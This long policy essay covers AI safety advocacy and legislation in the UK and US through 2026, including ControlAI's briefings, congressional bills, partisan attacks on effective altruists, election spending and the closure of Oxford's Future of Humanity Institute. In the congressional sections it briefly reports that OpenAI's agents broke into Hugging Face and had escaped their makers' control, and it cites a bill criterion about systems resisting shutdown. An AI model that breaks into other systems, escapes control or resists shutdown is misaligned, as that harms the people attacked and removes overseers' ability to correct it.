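lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, gives later figures and covers both countries. The post's authors belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose the conflict of interest.

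| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024 to May 2026 | About nine months from mid-2025 |
| Staff briefing lawmakers | About 3 | About 1.2 |
| Meetings | More than 160 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices |
| Lawmakers who signed a statement | 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster | None reported |
| Formal results | Two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment | None reported |

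The British figures are good evidence that briefings can change what legislators will say in public. Nearly all the signatures came before the summer of 2026, so that summer's AI incidents can't explain them. García Martínez also credits other causes, including sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development. The campaign had much less effect on the law. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons hadn't considered it by early May. ControlAI had mostly met backbenchers. Over roughly the same period, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

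The American figures are easy to misread. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff", but only 18 of them were members, about 3% of Congress. In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's first 140 introductory meetings were with parliamentarians. The period is also uncertain, because a ControlAI passage quoted in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* gives the same American totals for five months instead of nine. Torres's card offers lessons from "140+ congressional briefings", but these are almost certainly García Martínez's British briefings.

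ControlAI also reports that Americans have used its tools to send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. In Britain, lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails produced only five to ten signatures. ControlAI has an interest in making its results look good, since *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, argues that the group could have a real chance of securing an international ban with about $50 million a year.

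### The closed forums of 2023

Senators had heard about extreme risks in public long before 2026. In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) explained the loss-of-control argument in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He wrote that "competence is the problem", just as a chess player loses to a program because it plays better.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, moved much of the discussion behind closed doors. He organised nine AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the executives had extraordinary access and that the Senate never released a full record. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings instead.

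The forums led to a 2024 report, often called the roadmap, from Schumer's bipartisan working group. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story. Hickok and Rotenberg thought the report contained little about safeguards. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data failed to become law. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said in November 2026.

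Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, while Hickok and Rotenberg partly blamed the secrecy. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Hawley and Blumenthal had published their licensing framework and it didn't become law either. Companies were also lobbying hard. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a news report describing a campaign led by IBM and Meta that had already persuaded key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. If the report is right, any effect the early briefings had could fade within about a year.

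Interest had returned by the spring of 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that the discussion at a House subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April "took a turn toward the existential". But one member asked about pornographic images of real people, and another feared that an AI model with moral scruples might stop American forces from using lethal force. Some safety researchers had meanwhile turned to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that the field needed communicators more than further studies. He had appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI.

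### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, The Indian Express reports.

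Researchers had quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe to each other for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. Politicians understood the number as a plane passenger would, as a literal risk.

Members of Congress reacted immediately. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, describes a flurry of proposals on 9 September. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted urgent talks with China, and Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks. Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." *Congress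 gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

After Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown on 12 September, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona said that "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping". A group of House Democrats had already asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it advanced safeguards. They imagined a post-apocalyptic history called "Why Congress Slept", according to *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. Johnson refused emergency action, citing the race with China. The House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign.

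The best hope for a law was a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating with Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

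### The bills and the coalition letter

Lawmakers agreed that they should do something, but disagreed about almost everything else. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises most of the main bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
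|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Senators Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) and Thune (R) | Impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws |
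| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Sanders (I) and Representative Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Lieu (D) | Make developers keep the ability to shut systems down, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Hawley (R) and Murphy (D) | Let victims sue when AI agents hack their systems |

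The Sanders–Casar bill is the closest to what ControlAI asks for, but its ban might cover existing models that few people would call superintelligent if a system needed to meet only one or two of the bill's criteria for superintelligence. The criteria include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already met the second criterion in July.

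On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, which makes three main demands:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should have to evaluate advanced models and how companies develop them.
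- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The third demand conflicted with the Senate draft. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Even Public Citizen, which had helped organise the 2023 civil-rights briefing, signed a letter saying that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The alliance thus reached well beyond people who had always feared extinction, though some members may have cared mainly about keeping state laws.

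ControlAI didn't sign the letter, which proposed standards and audits, not a ban. The group says it doesn't support policies that fail to deal with the extinction risk from superintelligence.

### Briefings, incidents or insiders?

The timing suggests that insiders prompted Congress to act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, in July, but Hawley and Blumenthal didn't write to Sam Altman about the attack until the week Coxon resigned. The summer recess may explain part of the delay, but House members spoke up that week while still in recess. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Wall Street Journal story, said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Russell's testimony shows that some had already heard from one, but few members outside the committee would have read it.

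Insiders had warned Congress before, however, with much less effect. The heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, and the Senate responded with forums and a report. In 2026 lawmakers could also point to an AI system that had escaped its makers' control and attacked another company. Sanger and Volz add in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for a slowdown before Coxon resigned. The incidents probably made the warnings believable, and were hard to ignore because of those warnings. The coalition letter cited both in the same sentence.

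Prior briefings better explain which members were ready to act. Ted Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk years earlier, and Bill Foster had been going to events on AI safety. The two met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to discuss a select committee on AI the week before Coxon's resignation dominated the news. Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and Thune promised in July to address "catastrophic risks". These members already thought the subject mattered before Coxon drew attention to it. But Lieu and Foster were also unusually interested in technology, so they might have reached the same views without an advocate's help.

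The explanations also overlap. García Martínez's method relied on the names of insiders because lawmakers had little reason to believe her alone. Cruz and Trump's adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own.

Advocates could settle some of this by publishing a dated list of the offices they briefed. Researchers could then compare those offices with similar ones that had no briefing, before the July attack, between the attack and 8 September, and afterwards. If briefings mattered most, the briefed members should have spoken earlier and proposed more specific measures. If the incidents mattered most, both groups should have changed in July and August. A jump in both groups after 8 September would point to the insiders. Offices that accept a briefing are probably already more interested,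 so the best test would be to contact offices in random order. Comparing advocates' memos with the text of the bills would also help, since an unusual phrase that appears in both is better evidence of influence than a speech about danger.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction risk from AI.

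More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee, and Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both houses. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a House select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen on 1 December.

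Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which is close to what the coalition had asked for. It would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to help build better AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, had won a seat in the House and wanted independently verified safety standards.

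Any such bill will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. Cruz said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

None of the bills in the table had become law by 1 December 2026, and no federal statute required developers to test frontier models or report on their safety. California had already enacted rules for independent AI auditors on 9 September. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with data centres' energy costs but doesn't regulate AI models. Restrictions on chip exports had the best chance of any AI measure of passing before the new Congress met. House leaders of both parties supported adding them to the defence bill after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

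## How did the field become a target in party politics?

Politicians began to treat the researchers as a political faction when it looked as if the researchers' ideas might become law. The attacks were partisan because the Trump administration opposed most AI regulation, and because many of the best-known experts had worked for Biden or depended on funding from Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor.

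In 2023 a researcher from CSET or RAND could brief either party without much suspicion. Two years later, a new official could see that CSET's alumni had helped write Biden's chip controls, and that RAND had helped with the executive order Trump revoked on his first day. Leicht pointed out in 2025 that a single web search would show which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, California's bill on safety tests, and that this could be enough to discredit them. Vice President JD Vance had by then rejected "safety" as the theme of the international AI summits, and Leicht noticed little protest from Democrats. He thought AI safety's ties to the Democrats hurt it when they lost, but were too weak for the party to make it a priority.

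### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" that people had to understand before they could tame it (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

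Regulatory capture means a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sacks's argument therefore had support from a respectable theory, which critics in AI ethics had already applied to AI in 2023.

### Does licensing protect large firms?

Some costs of a licence, such as lawyers, safety tests and months of waiting, hardly depend on the applicant's size. Suppose they come to $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of a laboratory's $10 billion annual budget, but 20% of a start-up's $50 million budget. The laboratory may dislike the rule and still gain from it if its competitors lose more.

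Deborah Raji objected to licensing in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* because she feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for licensing, and in 2016 he had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy had replied that such rules would burden only companies rich enough to build frontier models. In the example above, the laboratory would pay $10 million and the start-up would pay nothing.

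Levine's argument holds only if a growing start-up can afford the licence by the time it reaches the threshold, and if officials keep the threshold up to date. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, so a fixed threshold will apply to smaller and smaller companies.

Raji's argument depends on regulation being a heavy burden for a serious challenger. A company ready to spend $1 billion on training won't give up because of $10 million in paperwork, but it might because of a refusal or a year's delay. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who had worked on the AI Bill of Rights, thought that any limit on who could work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies. His view is most plausible when officials have wide discretion, as they would have had under the Center for AI Policy's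 bill.

The political right revived the argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The Dossier, the newsletter that blamed Biden for China's AI industry, accused him of trying to create a cartel. It argued that compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors and protect the companies already ahead. Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation, and said the campaign might be a "Trojan horse".

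Raji and Sacks described the same mechanism, but Raji wanted Congress to deal with present harms and Sacks wanted fewer rules. To argue from regulatory capture to fewer rules, Sacks also has to show that no threshold could spare small firms, or that the dangers are too small to justify some loss of competition.

His claim about the states is weak if he meant state AI laws in general. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and one company can hardly be responsible for so many. The cartel charge is more serious, because if all the leading companies agree to slow down, none risks losing its place to another. But if the slowdown binds only the leaders, other companies can catch up, so the charge holds only if the rules slow those companies too.

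The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence of regulatory capture. Clark opposed licensing in 2023, and OpenAI's president later gave millions to a campaign against strict regulation, which is odd if such rules mainly protect companies like OpenAI. Anthropic paid for the opposite campaign. A company seeking capture would be likely to do that, but so would one sincerely worried about the risks.

Moskovitz's position has become more awkward since 2023. He and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the holding was worth $500 million in November 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares. That answers the accusation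 of greed, but the amount he can give away now depends partly on the success of a company that his grantees want the government to regulate.

### The attacks on effective altruists

In April 2026 the newsletter The Dossier reported that staff at the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First, a group meant to appeal to conservatives. Sacks called it "a censorship power play", and Elon Musk shared the post. The Dossier is openly hostile, but it says NBC News confirmed who the founders were. If so, conservatives had some reason to feel misled, and so did the critics in AI ethics who complained in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's influence was hidden.

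The larger campaign came in September, within days of Amodei's essay. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Sacks called groups linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Trump told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that the idea of an AI takeover was "a hoax". A White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a jibe at their interest in animal welfare (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The memo also called the movement's ideology globalist and cultish (Yáñez-Richards, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, 2026).

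Effective altruists were an easy target. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of them in which 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32. Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. Scribner notes, however, that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

The label also covered many people who had nothing to do with AI policy. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, replied that donors had given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, one of the movement's organisations, and that GiveWell estimates the money will save over 340,000 lives. He accepted that the administration was angry about the movement's work on human extinction rather than this giving.

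Other critics disagreed about what the donors wanted. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in a conservative student paper at Stanford, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. Shared donors are good evidence of a network, but much weaker evidence that its members planned the events of September together.

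The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. It became the main dispute because states were passing AI laws while Congress wasn't. Technology companies wanted one national standard, and most safety groups wanted to keep the state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong.

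In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

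Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the objection that a president can't cancel state laws. But the administration may not have needed that power, because Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version had lost important safety and testing requirements.

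The draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). More than 130 groups, including a large union and an environmental organisation, asked Congress to reject it. Their statements in Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* focus mainly on harm to children, pornographic deepfakes and the use of AI in life-or-death decisions. Some of Trump's allies also opposed the companies. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Sacks's interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base" (Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). The effective altruists, the opponents the administration named, were therefore a small part of the opposition.

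Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made the companies' strongest argument, that conflicting rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is the capture argument again, and it is stronger against 50 different laws on chatbots or hiring software than against a law that covers only a few frontier developers. The association also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue projected from its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

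### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides took the dispute into the elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wanted a single, light national standard. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Public First, founded by the former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, wanted stricter rules. Carson also led Americans for Responsible Innovation.

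| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which was published before the vote, and the rest from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two races were still uncalled at the time of that count. The win rates, 85% and 59%, say little about influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The contested races are more informative:

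| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, and Public First $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Public First spent over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California, House | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
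| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked group spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future spent over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but came out in favour of state AI rules |

The figures for Foushee come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and those for Wiener and Graham come from UA.News's *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

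Bores had written New York's law on frontier AI, so his defeat was supposed to frighten other legislators. The winning side also lost funding, because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that both networks then mostly avoided the general election. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

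Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the Democrats' landslide had many causes, and two-thirds of voters in an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Public First probably benefited from that opinion more than it contributed to it. The spending also made it harder for people in the field to claim neutrality. Researchers at CSET had no part in Public First's campaigns, but opponents could now describe everyone who wanted frontier rules as part of a movement with its own candidates, funded by an AI company.

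### Leicht's criticism

Leicht argued in 2025 that the approach of 2023, in which independent experts explained AI to politicians who knew little about it, no longer worked. He thought a cause needed voters who prioritized it, a party that adopted it, or proposals uncontroversial enough for both parties to pass quietly. AI safety had none of these. He warned against seeking quick victories through state laws or alliances with unions and environmentalists, because the movement would get the blame for whatever its partners wanted.

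The larger safety groups mostly ignored this advice. They allied with unions and child-safety campaigners, who helped defeat the moratorium, and by November 2026 many Democrats had won while attacking the AI industry. Leicht had acknowledged that accidents might change the politics, and the break-in at Hugging Face probably did. So his description of 2025 was good, but following his advice would have deprived the groups of useful allies.

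In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, he argued that a field dominated by one network of closely connected groups was an easy target, and that each large donation attracted money to the other side. He gave the Bores race as an example, though he put the spending for Bores at $19 million, more than the $15 million in the table. He also thought other candidates had learned from the race to avoid AI as an issue. He wanted many separate groups, including some that conservatives could trust.

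Leicht himself gave the case for concentration. He argued that Democrats will lead any regulation of technology and can't win a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so donors should support the one strategy that fits those limits. Trahan's decision in November to leave stronger state laws in place gives this argument some support, because her offer was better than the one Americans for Responsible Innovation had attacked in June. But Obernolte hadn't accepted the change by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. If the bill loses the Republican votes it needs in the Senate, Leicht's criticism of concentration will look much stronger.

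### Would it have happened outside Washington?

The fight over SB 1047 suggests that any serious attempt to regulate frontier AI would have met strong opposition. Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator in California, introduced the bill in February 2024, a year before Trump returned to office. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly every start-up. Start-up investors fought it anyway, partly because start-ups build on open models from large companies, which might have become more cautious about releasing them.

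OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that such rules favor the largest companies. Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he gave as a reason that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that was supposed to answer the capture argument.

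Opposition to SB 1047 in California didn't follow party lines. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, opposed the bill, and Musk supported it. Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener a year later.

In a second case, which shows what changed after 2024, the White House opposed a Republican legislator's AI bill in a Republican state, Utah. Doug Fiefia, a state representative, proposed that large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved his bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

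Companies and their investors would therefore have resisted these rules wherever the researchers worked. Working in Washington made it easier to turn that resistance into a partisan attack, because the experts had served in one administration and their donor's grants were on public record. But some of the attackers' most useful material came from the Bay Area, where Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and effective altruists had taken jobs at the leading laboratories. Staying there would not have removed those ties. The charge of partisanship also did not hurt Fiefia much with Republican voters, who gave him 69.5% of the vote in June against a sitting state senator.

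## What was lost by leaving universities and the Bay Area?

The clearest loss was in research on how the world should govern advanced AI in the long run. Officials in Washington had little use for it, and few people elsewhere took it up. Policy researchers also lost everyday contact with the people who build AI systems. It is less clear that they lost independence, because Oxford's researchers had come to rely on the same donor. It is also less clear that they lost willing listeners abroad, because the rivalry between the United States and China would have made many conversations harder anyway. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024 was a serious loss too, but the move to Washington didn't cause it.

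### Why did FHI close?

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Nick Bostrom called this "death by bureaucracy" in a statement to the Guardian, also quoted in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. Staff had a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, getting one small grant into FHI's account took that much work after the funder and the university had both approved it.

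Oxford explained much less. A spokesperson told Cherwell, the student newspaper, that the decision was difficult. In a longer statement, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, and it recognised FHI's important contribution. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, reports complaints from both FHI and the university. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy urged the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which was badly received.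 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Most of FHI's researchers weren't philosophers, and the institute had outgrown the faculty that housed it. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, was still open in the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024, so the faculty apparently objected to how FHI worked rather than to what it studied. Sandberg conceded that FHI had put too little effort into university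 politics.

In January 2023 Bostrom, FHI's director, apologised for a 1996 email in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it didn't consider him a racist. He says the university denied any link between the email and FHI's closure. The controversy can't have started FHI's trouble, since the freeze was already more than two years old, but the suspension kept him away for months while the institute's future was in doubt.

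Washington had little to do with any of this. FHI closed with a large part of its own 2018 grant unspent, so CSET's $55 million did not leave it short of money.

### What stayed in Oxford, Cambridge, London and Berkeley?

GovAI, Dafoe's group, survived because it had left the university in 2021. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior philosophers, went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift had also funded. Cambridge has had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its founding director, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence since 2016.

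Growth in London and the Bay Area was mostly in technical safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI, about twice what it had granted CSET by August 2021. The total isn't broken down by city, but it includes grants to universities and individual researchers as well as nonprofits, so not all of the money went to Washington with the policy people.

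Technical researchers were leaving universities too, but for companies and nonprofits. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department could afford. Universities would therefore have lost much of this field even if CSET had never opened. But *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference paper in sociology, describes researchers with mixed credentials who still connect universities with companies.

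### Which of Dafoe's questions survived?

Some of the people who knew the questions in Dafoe's 2018 agenda best were soon working on Washington's questions. They included Helen Toner, Remco Zwetsloot and Richard Danzig, whom Dafoe thanked for their help with the agenda. The table gives examples of what happened to each part of it.

| Part of the agenda | In Washington | Elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
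| Measuring and forecasting AI progress | CSET's data on researchers, papers and chips | New surveys of AI experts in 2022 and 2023 | Continued in both |
| AI safety, and whether outsiders can check it | Briefs on accidents; government tests of models | Nonprofits and companies in London and the Bay Area | Grew |
| Domestic politics | Bills, and the fight over state laws | Oxford research on automation and jobs | Continued, with a narrower focus in Washington |
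| International political economy | Chip supply chains and export controls | Little | Narrowed |
| Security and races | China's technology, military AI, theft of models | Cambridge research on the danger of race talk | Grew, mostly in Washington |
| Ways to avoid or end a race | Little before 2023 | An Oxford study of the 1946 plan for atomic energy; MIRI's proposals for a halt | Continued, mostly elsewhere |
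| Ideal governance | Almost nothing | The "windfall clause"; Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* | Mostly lapsed |

The questions about wealth narrowed a great deal. Dafoe had asked whether companies might move abroad to escape the taxes that pay for retraining workers, and whether countries could agree on a global tax system to stop them. None of CSET's four priorities for 2026 covers either question, and Commerce Department officials, who can restrict chips, can do little about a global tax.

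Ideal governance was already the weakest part of the field in 2018. The move to Washington made it less likely to recover, because the new jobs were for people who could answer a committee's question within a month. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, still surveys the field's problems and proposals, but it doesn't provide a design for an institution.

Dafoe wanted to start early because he thought people might agree to share the gains from AI while nobody knew who would receive them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues attempted this in 2020, while FHI was still growing, by proposing the windfall clause, a mechanism for spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with private owners. By 2026 the likely winners, such as Anthropic's shareholders, were easy to name. People who expect to win have much less reason to promise to share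 the gains, so it may be impossible to make up for this part of the delay.

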